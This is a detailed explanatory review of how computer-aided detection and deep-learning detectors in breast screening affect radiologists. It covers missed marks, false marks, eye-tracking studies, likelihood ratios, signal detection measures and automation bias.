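(48/82 × 0.0202) − (34/82 × 0.0372) = 0.0118 − 0.0154 = −0.0036

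This matches the overall change in the table because an overall average is the weighted average of its parts. With 50 readers, it amounts to about 48 more suspicious ratings for marked features and 63 fewer for unmarked ones.

The gains and losses cancel out when *p* × *g* equals (1 − *p*) × *l*, which happens when *p* = *l* / (*g* + *l*). Here that is 0.0372 / 0.0574, or about 0.65. Alberdi and colleagues did not report this break-even share, which is calculated from their figures. The software marked 48 of the 82 features (59%). If the gain and loss had stayed the same, it would have needed to mark at least 54 for CAD to help overall.

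The 65% threshold is very imprecise. Using the lower confidence bound for the gain raises it to nearly 100%, while using the smallest plausible loss lowers it to 37%. The threshold also varies between studies. In Taplin's study, radiologists gained 0.4 points on marked masses and lost 7.3 on unmarked ones, which would put the threshold at 95%.

The gain and loss could also change if the software improved. The features that better software left unmarked would probably be harder to see, and readers might come to trust a missing mark more. The loss for each unmarked cancer could then grow even though there would be fewer of them.

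#### Features and patients

A manufacturer's sensitivity figure is not directly comparable with the 65% threshold. Such figures usually count a cancer as detected if the software marks it in at least one place, and they include obvious cancers that every reader would recall anyway. In the British trial, the software marked 75% of the cancers by that measure, but only 59% of the individual features in the 45 less obvious cases.

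A reader who dismisses one suspicious feature of a cancer may still recall the woman because of another. For whole cases, the 2005 analysis implies a gain of 1.6 points for marked cancers and a loss of 2.3 points for unmarked ones. With 75% of cancers marked, the formula gives a net gain of 0.6 points, which matches the trial's result. CAD slightly reduced the number of features that readers judged suspicious and slightly increased the number of cancers they recalled, but neither change was significant.

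Taylor and his team ran a second study with 35 of the readers and a set of cases designed to favour CAD. Readers had previously missed all 44 cancers in the set, and the researchers preferentially chose cancers that the software had marked. If the formula is right, CAD should do better on such a set. Sensitivity rose more than in the first study, from 78% to 81%, but the increase was just short of statistical significance, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4.

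### Which readers gained and which lost

The formula uses one average gain and one average loss, but the effect of CAD may depend on the reader and on how hard the cancer is to see. Povyakalo and colleagues examined both in the same trial. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, so a cancer that 30 of the 50 readers missed has a difficulty of 0.6.

They measured each reader's skill by discriminating ability, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity alone would be an inadequate measure because a reader can raise it by recalling more women. A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 15% of women without it has a discriminating ability of 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. Without CAD, the readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

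#### The two regressions

Povyakalo and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other measurements. They used one regression to estimate the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty without CAD, and another to estimate it with CAD. The impact of CAD is the probability with CAD minus the probability without it.

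The researchers used a stepwise procedure to choose the shape of these relationships from the data. Each model began with only a constant, and the procedure added or removed terms for difficulty, ability and combinations of the two. A new term stayed only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for added complexity. Both final models contained terms that combined difficulty with ability, so the effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on the reader's ability.

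Impact can also be calculated from aided and hindered decisions. The probability of recall with CAD is the probability of an aided decision plus the probability that the reader recalls the cancer both times. The probability of recall without CAD is the probability of a hindered decision plus that same probability of recalling it both times. When one is subtracted from the other, the shared part disappears:

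impact = probability of an aided decision − probability of a hindered decision

Across all readers and cancers, the difference is (220 − 202) / 2,988, or 0.6 percentage points. The researchers used the regressions to look for combinations of reader and cancer where this difference was much larger or negative. As a check, they modelled aided and hindered decisions directly and found the same pattern.

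#### A small gain for most readers and a large loss for a few

The researchers plotted the estimated impact for every combination of difficulty and ability, and used the plot to choose cutoffs for grouping the readers and cancers. Six of the 50 readers had a discriminating ability of at least 0.65, and 15 of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of at least 0.5. The researchers then compared the groups' actual recalls with and without CAD.

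With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). The gain was larger in absolute terms because it applied to more readings. CAD added about 32 recalls in nearly 2,000 readings of the easier cancers and removed about 13 in 89 readings of the harder ones.

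The researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the estimated effects, so the confidence intervals make the results look more certain than they are. Dividing lines drawn where an effect seems to change direction tend to produce groups that differ, even if part of the pattern is due to chance. The groups would need testing on new readers and cases.

Some of the six readers may also have reached the top group partly by luck. The researchers ranked readers by their results without CAD, so anyone who had an unusually good unaided session would probably have done worse in the other session, with or without marks. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that the two were unrelated. Without CAD, the top six had also recalled 40% of the harder cancers,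 compared with 29% for everyone else.

If the top six had merely been lucky, their sensitivity on these cancers should have fallen back towards 29%. With CAD it fell to about 26%, so luck could explain most of the loss, though perhaps not all of it.

The 2008 analysis of individual features dealt with this problem by calculating difficulty and ability from the two sessions combined. The best 10% to 20% of readers still did significantly worse with CAD on features of moderate difficulty. However, the analysis covered only features the software had correctly marked, so missing marks cannot explain this result. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that marks might distract the best readers, or that these readers had seen so many false marks that a mark made them less suspicious of a borderline feature.

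The software failed to mark 11 of the 15 harder cancers, which fits the idea that missing marks caused the loss, but the case-level results do not establish this. When Povyakalo and colleagues repeated the group comparison separately for marked and unmarked cancers, they found no significant impact in either set. Splitting the data left few readings in each group, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

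Some of the regression estimates show much larger effects than the group results, but they deserve little weight. In one model, CAD lowered the estimated probability of recall from 71% to 28% for correctly marked cancers of medium difficulty. That estimate was for a reader with a discriminating ability of 0.758, which only the best of the 50 readers had.

#### Reader skill in other studies

*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, a study of 20 readers, gives some support to the idea that CAD helps weaker readers more. On cases that were either normal or contained a mass, the sensitivity of 13 residents rose from 63% to 68% with CAD, while that of seven breast radiologists went from 74% to 73%. Sensitivity fell from 78% to 72% among the four less experienced radiologists, who had been more sensitive without CAD, and rose from 69% to 76% among the three more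 experienced ones. With so few readers, these changes could also be a return to average after unusually good or bad unaided readings.

A radiologist's experience does not reliably indicate their measured ability. In Cole's study, the radiologists who improved with CAD were not the less experienced ones. The British trial is therefore stronger evidence that CAD's effects vary between readers than it is for any rule about who should use it.

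### Cancers that are hard for both readers and software

CAD is most useful when it marks cancers that readers would have missed. In the British trial, it tended to mark the ones readers would have recalled anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues report that the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 harder ones (27%).

These counts add up to 41 marked cancers, but another table in the same paper lists 45. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, because even if the four extra cancers all belonged to the harder group, the software would have marked only 8 of those 15, or 53%.

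The readers' results show the same overlap. Without CAD, they missed 14% of the cancers that the software marked and 57% of those it did not. The Florence cases in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* are an independent example. The software marked most of the clear misses but only a quarter of the faint ones.

Strigini and colleagues describe this overlap with a covariance, a number that measures how far two things vary together. Here it compares the reader's and the software's chances of missing each cancer:

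probability that both miss = (probability that the software misses × probability that the reader misses) + covariance

If the two kinds of miss were unrelated, the covariance would be zero. In the British trial the software missed 25% of cancers and unaided readers missed 24.7%, so if the misses were unrelated, both would have missed the cancer in about 6.2% of readings. Both missed it in 14.3%, which makes the covariance about 0.081. A negative covariance would have meant that the software was especially good at finding what readers missed.

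This overlap greatly reduced what CAD could offer. If the software's misses had been unrelated to the readers', it would have correctly marked the cancer in about 556 of the readers' 741 unaided misses, but it did so in 314. Sensitivity could therefore have risen by at most 10.5 points instead of 18.6, even before any loss on unmarked cancers. These numbers come from a set of cases in which a third of the cancers had been missed at screening, and they would differ in an ordinary screening programme.

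Two CAD systems with the same sensitivity can therefore differ greatly in value. In an invented example, a reader misses 25 of 100 cancers, and two systems each mark 75 of the 100. The first marks 10 of the cancers that the reader misses, and the second marks 20, so the second could prevent twice as many misses. But the second also leaves unmarked 20 of the cancers that the reader finds, compared with 10 for the first, so it could do more harm if the reader treated a missing mark as reassurance.

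Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue in the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection* that making the reader or the software more accurate on average may do little to improve their joint decisions. Those decisions depend more on how often the software fails on the same cases as the unaided reader, and how often its errors change a decision the reader would have got right.

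## How a missing mark changes search and judgement

A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by never looking at the spot, or by looking at it and dismissing it because it has no mark. Telling readers not to drop any of their own suspicions can only prevent the second kind of miss, while getting them to search longer mainly helps prevent the first.

Recall decisions do not show whether a missing mark changed the reader's search or their judgement. The paper diagrams from the British trial are more informative. Readers were less likely to note an unmarked feature at all when they had CAD, which suggests a weaker search. But a reader who glanced at a feature and immediately rejected it might also have left it off the diagram. Researchers have to track readers' eyes to find out where they look.

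### Where people look

In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe recorded the eye movements of 47 untrained observers who looked for a letter T among letter Ls. A simulated CAD system marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

In the first of two experiments, the marks showed where a target might be. With the marks, observers detected more targets overall, but they missed more of the unmarked ones than they did without CAD and looked at a smaller share of the image. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was rather than where to find it. Observers again looked at less of the image, but the marks neither helped them significantly nor made them miss significantly more unmarked targets. A less complete search therefore doesn't always produce more misses.

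Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested second-look reading in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* They asked 52 non-experts to look for clusters of microcalcifications in 100 synthetic images, with and without CAD, and tracked the eyes of 48 of them. Before any marks appeared, people in the CAD condition had looked at significantly less of the image than they did without CAD. This is direct evidence against the 1998 safety argument's assumption that readers who know the marks are coming will search as thoroughly as readers without software.

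The weaker first search did not clearly reduce detection, though. People found significantly more of the marked targets with CAD, and their sensitivity for unmarked targets did not differ significantly between the two conditions. They may have looked again at the rest of the image once the marks were on, or the parts they skipped may seldom have contained a target. With 52 people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a slight loss of sensitivity. Du-Crow and colleagues concluded that studies of CAD's benefit should account for the change in the first search, which sequential studies cannot do.

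AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of radiologists looking for polyps on CT scans of the colon. CAD drew their attention to polyps sooner, but they also spent longer on the scans.

### Rare cancers and wrong marks

People tend to stop searching early when targets are rare. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did. They also cite eye-tracking work in which people missed most of the rare targets they failed to report because they stopped searching before looking at them. Stopping early is usually the right decision when almost every image is clear, and a missing mark could make stopping seem even safer.

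Kunar and colleagues pasted masses from a database of mammograms onto normal ones. Each of their first four experiments had 24 untrained participants, who pressed one key if they saw a mass and another if they didn't. In the first experiment everyone looked for a single known cancer, without CAD. They missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the images contained one and 10.2% when 2% did.

The second experiment marked some images with a red box, which appeared at the same time as the image. Of the 100 rare cancers, 60 were inside a box, 20 were on images with the box elsewhere, and 20 were on images with no box. About a quarter of the cancer-free images also had a box. Participants knew that the box could be wrong or absent. The third and fourth experiments repeated the comparison with four kinds of cancer and four kinds of benign mass, so that participants could no longer memorise one target.

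| Share of cancers missed | One known cancer, rare | Several kinds of mass, rare | Several kinds of mass, common |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD not in use | 10.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Box only elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% | 24.8% |
| No box | 25.8% | 16.3% | 13.5% |

People searching for one rare, known cancer with CAD missed two and a half times as many on images with no box as people in the experiment without CAD. The difference was significant, but the experiments used different people, and the one with CAD had 5,000 low-prevalence images instead of 1,000, so boredom may have caused some of the extra misses.

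A box in the wrong place did less harm than no box. One likely reason is that any box, even a misplaced one, suggested that the image might contain a cancer. Based on the image counts, 6.4% of images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of those without. People also rejected cancer-free images faster when there was no box, in an average of 0.67 seconds instead of 0.75, so they may have searched them less. Alberdi's 60-case study also showed a larger loss in cases with no marks than in cases with marks only away from the cancer.

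When people looked for several kinds of mass, the order reversed. A misplaced box did the most harm, and for rare cancers an absent box did no harm detectable in the miss rates. But people in this experiment were also much readier to report a mass, doing so on 32% of the empty images that had no box, compared with 13% of the empty images in the experiment without CAD. People who report masses more often will miss fewer cancers, whatever their skill, so the miss rate alone is misleading here.

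Misplaced boxes may have affected judgement as well as search. After reporting a mass, participants had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. They classified 60% of the cancers correctly when the box was elsewhere and 74% when there was no box. However, they did not have to point to the mass, so some may have classified a harmless patch inside the box instead of the cancer.

### What untrained observers can show about radiologists

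Researchers can run experiments with volunteers that would be impractical with radiologists. Kunar and colleagues could show each person thousands of images, choose which cancers had marks, and control how rare those cancers were. They note that some screening studies have had only two or three readers. Evans and colleagues took six months to slip 50 mammograms with cancers into a screening service's normal workload. Readers there missed more cancers than they did when cancers were common, although other clinical studies found no effect of prevalence.

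The tasks differ from screening in ways that affect failures of search and failures of judgement unequally. Kunar and colleagues chose positions where the mass was clearly distinguishable once a person looked straight at it, so most misses of the single known cancer were probably failures of search. In real screening, a cancer can look so much like normal tissue that the reader sees it and still rejects it. The volunteers also judged one image in a second or two, whereas a radiologist has four images, often has earlier mammograms to compare them with, and knows from experience where cancers tend to be.

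These experiments are good evidence that marks can make people search less of an image, but they do not show how often radiologists miss a cancer for that reason. In their 2005 reanalysis, Alberdi and colleagues considered it plausible that missing marks had made professional readers less attentive, but found no evidence of it in the trial or the 60-case study. Neither study was well suited to finding such evidence, because neither tracked the readers' eye movements.

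### Why a missing mark is evidence

A reader who has noticed a doubtful shadow has good reason to consider the missing mark. The mark's absence would be worthless as evidence only if the software left cancers and cancer-free cases unmarked at the same rate.

In each of the British trial's three 60-case sets, which Alberdi and colleagues describe, one or two cancers and between six and 11 cancer-free cases had no marks. Over the three sets, that makes four or five of the 60 cancers, or about 7.5%, and between 23 and 28 of the 120 cancer-free cases, or about 21.3%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a missing mark should change the reader's mind:

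likelihood ratio = 7.5% / 21.3% ≈ 0.35

At a ratio of 1, a missing mark would carry no information, and at 0 it would rule out cancer. The 0.35 figure is approximate. The counts in the 2005 reanalysis imply only 21 unmarked cancer-free cases, which would put the ratio between 0.38 and 0.48.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of cancer when a mammogram has no marks equal the odds before looking at anything multiplied by this ratio. If 0.6% of screened women have cancer, the initial odds are 6 to 994, or about 0.0060. Multiplying by 0.35 gives 0.0021, a probability of about 0.21%. Among 10,000 such women, about 2,100 would have no marks, and four or five of them would have cancer.

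The presence of marks is much less informative than their absence. By the same figures, the chance of cancer is 0.7% when the software has marked something, barely above the 0.6% for all women. That is an increase of about a sixth, compared with a drop of about two-thirds when there are no marks. As Alberdi and colleagues argued, readers who found the marks distracting had a rational basis for paying more attention to their absence.

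#### Who gains and who loses

Treating a missing mark as evidence against cancer reduces false alarms. In the trial, readers recalled 15.5% of the unmarked cancer-free cases without CAD and 9.7% with it. At those rates, there would be about 120 fewer false recalls among the 2,100 unmarked women. If readers also lost 25 percentage points of sensitivity on unmarked cancers, as in the 60-case study, they would miss about one more of the four or five cancers in this group. Relying on the missing mark can therefore be right for almost all of these women while harming only those whose cancer the software failed to mark. The reduction in false recalls would be smaller in routine screening, where readers recall far fewer healthy women, and the 25-point loss is the largest estimate available.

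The habit also depends on the software performing as it did before. About 15% of the unmarked cases in the trial were cancers, but in the 60-case set the share was at least a third. Readers who applied what they had learned in the trial to this set gave the missing marks too much weight.

In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues dispute the common assumption that experience cures readers of relying too much on missing marks. Readers learn from experience that the software makes mistakes, but they also learn that a missing mark is normally right. Screening readers get little evidence to the contrary, and it may take years to arrive.

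#### Faint cancers

The likelihood ratio of 0.35 averages over all the cancers in the trial, including obvious ones that no reader needed help with, so it is the wrong number for a faint shadow. Suppose a reader thinks a faint shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer. Applying 0.35 would lower this to about 4%, which might be enough for her to dismiss it.

In Povyakalo and colleagues' main count, however, the software failed to mark 11 of the 15 cancers that at least half of the readers missed. Even if it never marked a harmless shadow of this kind, the likelihood ratio for a missing mark would be 11/15, or 0.73, so the reader's estimate should fall no lower than 7.5%. Fifteen cancers are too few to settle the exact figure, but the difference arises because software and readers tend to miss the same cancers. A missing mark is therefore least informative in the cases where readers are most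 tempted to use it.

#### What false marks do to the evidence

The handbook chapter suggests that when false marks are common, the absence of a mark is more informative than its presence. That comparison is correct, but extra false marks make both less informative. If the software left only 10% of cancer-free cases unmarked and still missed 7.5% of cancers, the likelihood ratio for a missing mark would rise from 0.35 to 0.75, and the absence of a mark would be very weak evidence that a case is cancer-free.

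In the experiments by Zheng and Poller, adding false marks made radiologists worse at finding unmarked abnormalities. This is hard to explain if the whole effect comes from sensible reasoning, because readers who weighed the evidence correctly should have relied less on the absence of a mark and missed fewer abnormalities. Distraction explains the result better. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that false marks hold a reader's attention on harmless areas and leave less time to search the others.

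### Telling cancers apart and being willing to recall them

Signal detection theory gives a way to measure whether readers with CAD became worse at recognising unmarked cancers or just more reluctant to recall patients. It assumes that every case raises some level of suspicion in the reader, that cancers raise more on average than other cases, and that the reader recalls any patient whose case exceeds a cutoff.

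Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between a reader's average suspicion for cancers and for cancer-free cases, in standard deviations. A reader who cannot tell the two apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion, written c, is the position of the reader's cutoff for recall relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reader leans towards not recalling, and a higher c means she needs stronger evidence to recall.

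Both measures come from the hit rate H, which is the share of cancers recalled, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of cancer-free cases recalled:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Among the cases with no marks in the 60-case study, readers with CAD recalled 21% of the cancers and 6% of the cancer-free cases. The z values are −0.81 and −1.56, which give a d′ of 0.75 and a c of 1.18. The table compares these values with those for readers who had no CAD and those for cases with marks.

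| Cases | Readers | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | With CAD | 21% | 6% | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| No marks | Without CAD | 46% | 12% | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| Some marks | With CAD | 66% | 8% | 1.83 | 0.49 |
| Some marks | Without CAD | 77% | 13% | 1.88 | 0.19 |

Alberdi and colleagues did not report d′ or c. The values here are calculated from their percentages, which pool the decisions of two groups of readers. Pooling people with different cutoffs distorts both measures, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact values.

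For cases with no marks, readers with CAD were worse at telling cancers from cancer-free cases and less willing to recall. The lower willingness to recall accounts for most of the additional missed cancers. If discrimination had stayed at 1.08 and only their criterion for recall had risen to 1.18, the hit rate would have fallen from 46% to 26%. It actually fell to 21%.

The missing marks may not have caused all of this reluctance. Readers with CAD were also less willing than readers without it to recall cases that had marks. Their c was 0.30 higher for those cases and 0.54 higher for cases with no marks. More than half of the 0.54 difference could therefore reflect a generally cautious group of readers or a general effect of using CAD.

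The drop in discrimination appeared almost entirely in unmarked cases, and it depends heavily on six cancers that were probably invisible. When those six are excluded, the hit rates for unmarked cases are 33% with CAD and 54% without it. The gap in d′, which measures discrimination, then halves from 0.33 to 0.16, while the gap in c, which measures how readily readers recall a case, falls only from 0.54 to 0.46. The evidence that readers wanted more proof before recalling an unmarked case is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became worse at seeing the cancer.

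If readers take a missing mark as reassurance, their criterion should be higher. A lower d′ fits better with a weaker search, since a reader who never looks at the site of a cancer cannot tell that case from a normal one. Neither measure can prove which happened, because a reader who searches less will also recall fewer cases.

The same calculation helps explain why Kunar's volunteers missed slightly fewer rare cancers on images with no box than people did without CAD. Their d′, which allows for how often they reported masses that weren't there, was about 1.4, compared with 2.0 in the experiment without CAD. They were worse at telling images with a cancer from images without one, but they missed fewer cancers because they were more willing to report one. Again, the two experiments used different people, and those with CAD had a much longer task.

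### Using the marks to make the decision

The designers of early CAD systems meant the marks only to direct attention, but researchers saw readers use them to decide whether a spot was cancer. The researchers filmed readers in the trial and in everyday screening for about a month, and asked some of them to think aloud. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that having seen it she would probably recall the woman. In other cases, readers treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall.

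The readers also tried to work out why the software had marked one thing and not another. Over time they came to believe they could predict its marks, and they often said they had expected a particular one. A reader who is sure that the software always marks a certain type of shadow could therefore be more reassured when it leaves one unmarked.

Alberdi and colleagues conjecture in their handbook chapter that readers using CAD can miss an unmarked cancer even if they follow the instructions exactly. Suppose that a reader without CAD would recall a borderline case to be safe. With CAD, she provisionally decides against recall because she expects a mark to appear if she should reconsider. No mark appears, so the woman is not recalled. The reader has not cancelled a recall or dropped a finding because of a missing mark, so a rule against doing so would make no difference. A sequential study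 would not detect this kind of loss either.

#### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term automation bias for situations in which people make more errors with a computer aid than without it. Mosier and colleagues introduced it in 1998, in a study of pilots in simulated flights. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. In mammography, recalling a woman because of a false mark is an error of commission, and failing to recall a woman because the software did not mark her cancer is an error of omission.

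The handbook chapter describes later experiments in which Skitka and colleagues gave students a similar monitoring task. The students knew that the automated aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were completely reliable, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Skitka's team attributed the errors, especially those of omission, to complacency or reduced vigilance.

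Alberdi and colleagues were wary of applying this explanation to mammography because the students could have got the right answer from another instrument, whereas the readers in the trial had only an ambiguous X-ray and the software's output. They also objected to the word "complacency" because it implies the person is at fault. They cited the psychologist Neville Moray, who argued that the problem often lies in the design of the automated tool.

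Another reason for caution about these labels is that "automation bias" describes a result, people doing worse with the aid, without identifying the cause. Searching less thoroughly, dropping a suspicion and setting a higher threshold for recall would all count as errors of omission, but they need different remedies.

Skill may not protect people either. The chapter cites a study of spelling and grammar checkers by Galletta and colleagues, in which errors that the software failed to flag harmed the performance of skilled users more than that of less skilled ones. Similarly, in the British trial, the most discriminating readers seemed to lose the most on difficult cancers. Skilled people have more to lose because they would have caught more of the errors by themselves.

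Alberdi and colleagues doubted that readers could follow an instruction to ignore missing marks. Experts recognise patterns partly without conscious reasoning, so they may not notice that a missing mark has influenced them. Readers who did follow the instruction would lose information that is useful on average. Alberdi and colleagues suggested instead training readers to give a missing mark about the right weight, which should be small for a faint shadow.

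### Correct marks that readers dismiss

Radiologists who find a missing mark reassuring do not necessarily trust the marks they see. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt, Linver and colleagues, 2012) studied how often radiologists act on correct marks. According to *AJR*, a Health Imaging news report on the study, the average radiologist found 3.75 additional cancers with CAD but ignored 9.25 others that the software had correctly marked. The average radiologist therefore dismissed 71% of the 13 cancers that they had first overlooked and the software had marked. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct marks and got more help from CAD.

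Useful marks are rare, which makes this easier to understand. At the rates given earlier, the ImageChecker makes about 2,060 marks for every 1,000 women screened, of whom eight have cancer. A reader who recalls 80% of cancers misses one or two of the eight. In the British trial, the software correctly marked the cancer in 42% of the readings where an unaided reader missed it. If the same held in screening, about one in every 3,000 marks would point out a cancer that the reader had missed. Nishikawa and colleagues thought that so many false marks, and so few useful ones, made it hard for radiologists to gain confidence in CAD.

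A reader can therefore learn from the same experience to dismiss marks and to trust their absence. Both habits are right in the great majority of cases. Together they could explain why Taplin found that radiologists gained almost no sensitivity for marked masses and lost sensitivity for unmarked ones.

How often readers dismiss correct marks depends on which cancers the researchers count. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* describes a study of 201 cancers in which single readers using CAD failed to recall only 16 that the software had correctly marked. They ignored six of 117 correctly marked masses, five of 48 clusters of microcalcifications and four of seven distortions in the structure of the breast. These totals include cancers that the readers would have recalled anyway, whereas Nishikawa's 71% covers only those that the radiologist had overlooked. The two results are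 closer for subtle cancers, since the single readers ignored 12 of 31.

When the software marks a cancer in only one of the two views of a breast, the missing mark can make the correct one less convincing. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* reports that readers rejected correct marks twice as often in such cases. In another study it describes, CAD marked 65% of masses in only one view. Stamatia Destounis, the radiologist who presented that study, warned that CAD could lead an undecided reader to decide against further tests.

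## Reader studies with deep-learning detectors that are wrong or silent

The ImageChecker left a quarter of the cancers in the British trial unmarked and put false marks on most of the cancer-free cases. Deep-learning detectors, which most papers call AI, make far fewer false marks but still leave cancers unmarked. In a Japanese test described in *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* (2026), a detector found 100 of 127 cancers and correctly passed 493 of 549 breasts without cancer.

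In *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* (2022), Park, Kang and colleagues reviewed the earlier mammograms of 204 women with breast cancer and judged that 34 showed a cancer that someone should have caught. A deep-learning detector made by the Korean company Lunit located 27 of the 34. It found all five distortions of breast structure, a sign that older CAD often left unmarked. The seven cancers it left unmarked were all asymmetries, areas of tissue with no match in the other breast, and five of them showed in only one of the two views.

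People can often see cancers that a detector misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either AI or human screening had missed when the two disagreed. The cancers missed by the AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by people. A reader who trusts the detector too much could therefore miss small cancers that they would have found alone.

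### Ratings that were wrong on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean nothing suspicious, 3 means probably benign, and 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer. The researchers made the system's suggested category correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

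| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Even this group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

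A suggestion that is too low for a cancer resembles a missing mark, while one that is too high resembles a false mark. The percentages in the table combine the two. Dratsch and colleagues highlight a difference between experience groups when suggestions were too high. On their measure of bias, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. This is evidence that inexperienced radiologists are more easily led into false alarms. It does not show how many cancers radiologists would miss, especially since a rating can be wrong by one category without changing the decision to recall.

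The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so the table compares different mammograms rather than the same ones with and without help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a real product should be. The first ten suggestions were correct to make the AI credible.

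A later experiment tested whether radiologists are less influenced by altered AI ratings if they record their own rating first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan shifted 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category and had six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding, they followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they had already recorded their own, they revised it towards the altered rating in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

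These rates are much higher than the 2% of ratings that radiologists changed in Cole's study of older CAD. One likely reason is that a whole-case rating can contradict the reader's judgment, whereas a missing mark only fails to confirm a suspicion. Radiologists might have chosen the altered rating anyway in some of the 65 readings that matched it, so the 33.9% is the clearer sign of influence. But AuntMinnieEurope does not separate upward from downward shifts in ratings, so this study also does not show how often the advice led readers to dismiss a cancer.

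### Less of the breast, more of the lesion

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eye movements of 12 breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions. The radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, with and without a detector that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

With the detector, readers looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the lesion instead of 4.4. The volunteers in the experiments by Drew and Du-Crow also looked at less of the image with CAD. Average sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, just short of statistical significance, and specificity hardly changed. The area under the curve (AUC) rose significantly, from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random cancer-free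 case.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair if the detector marks the cancer. If it doesn't, the reader needed to search the skipped tissue, and the study's main results do not separate marked from unmarked cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that Jeremy Wolfe, who worked with Drew on the letter-search experiments, called the rise in AUC "modest" and asked for tests at the low cancer rates of real screening.

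### Cancers that the detector missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did report these cancers separately. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's detector, which marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the detector got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cancer-free cases.

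For the 14 missed cancers, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the detector to 39% with it, so the typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten. The drop of 32 percentage points is larger than the 25 points in Alberdi's 60-case study, and here the same people read the cases with and without the detector.

The detector may not have caused the whole 32-point difference. All readers did the unaided session first, and in the second session they also recalled fewer of the cancer-free women whom the detector had wrongly marked, raising specificity for those cases from 21% to 39%. If readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone, that could explain roughly half of the difference.

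The scores beside the marks are another possible explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without the detector, but only two did when they used it. A low score may have reassured them about a spot that had worried them, so a low-scoring mark could have much the same effect as no mark.

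Readers also searched a little less with the detector. On the missed cancers, their eyes paused 0.44 times per second with it and 0.47 times without it, a difference of less than one pause over a 25-second reading. Taib, whom Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attributes the undetected cancers to this reduced effort. But such a small difference seems unlikely to explain by itself why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found without the detector, so their judgement probably changed as well.

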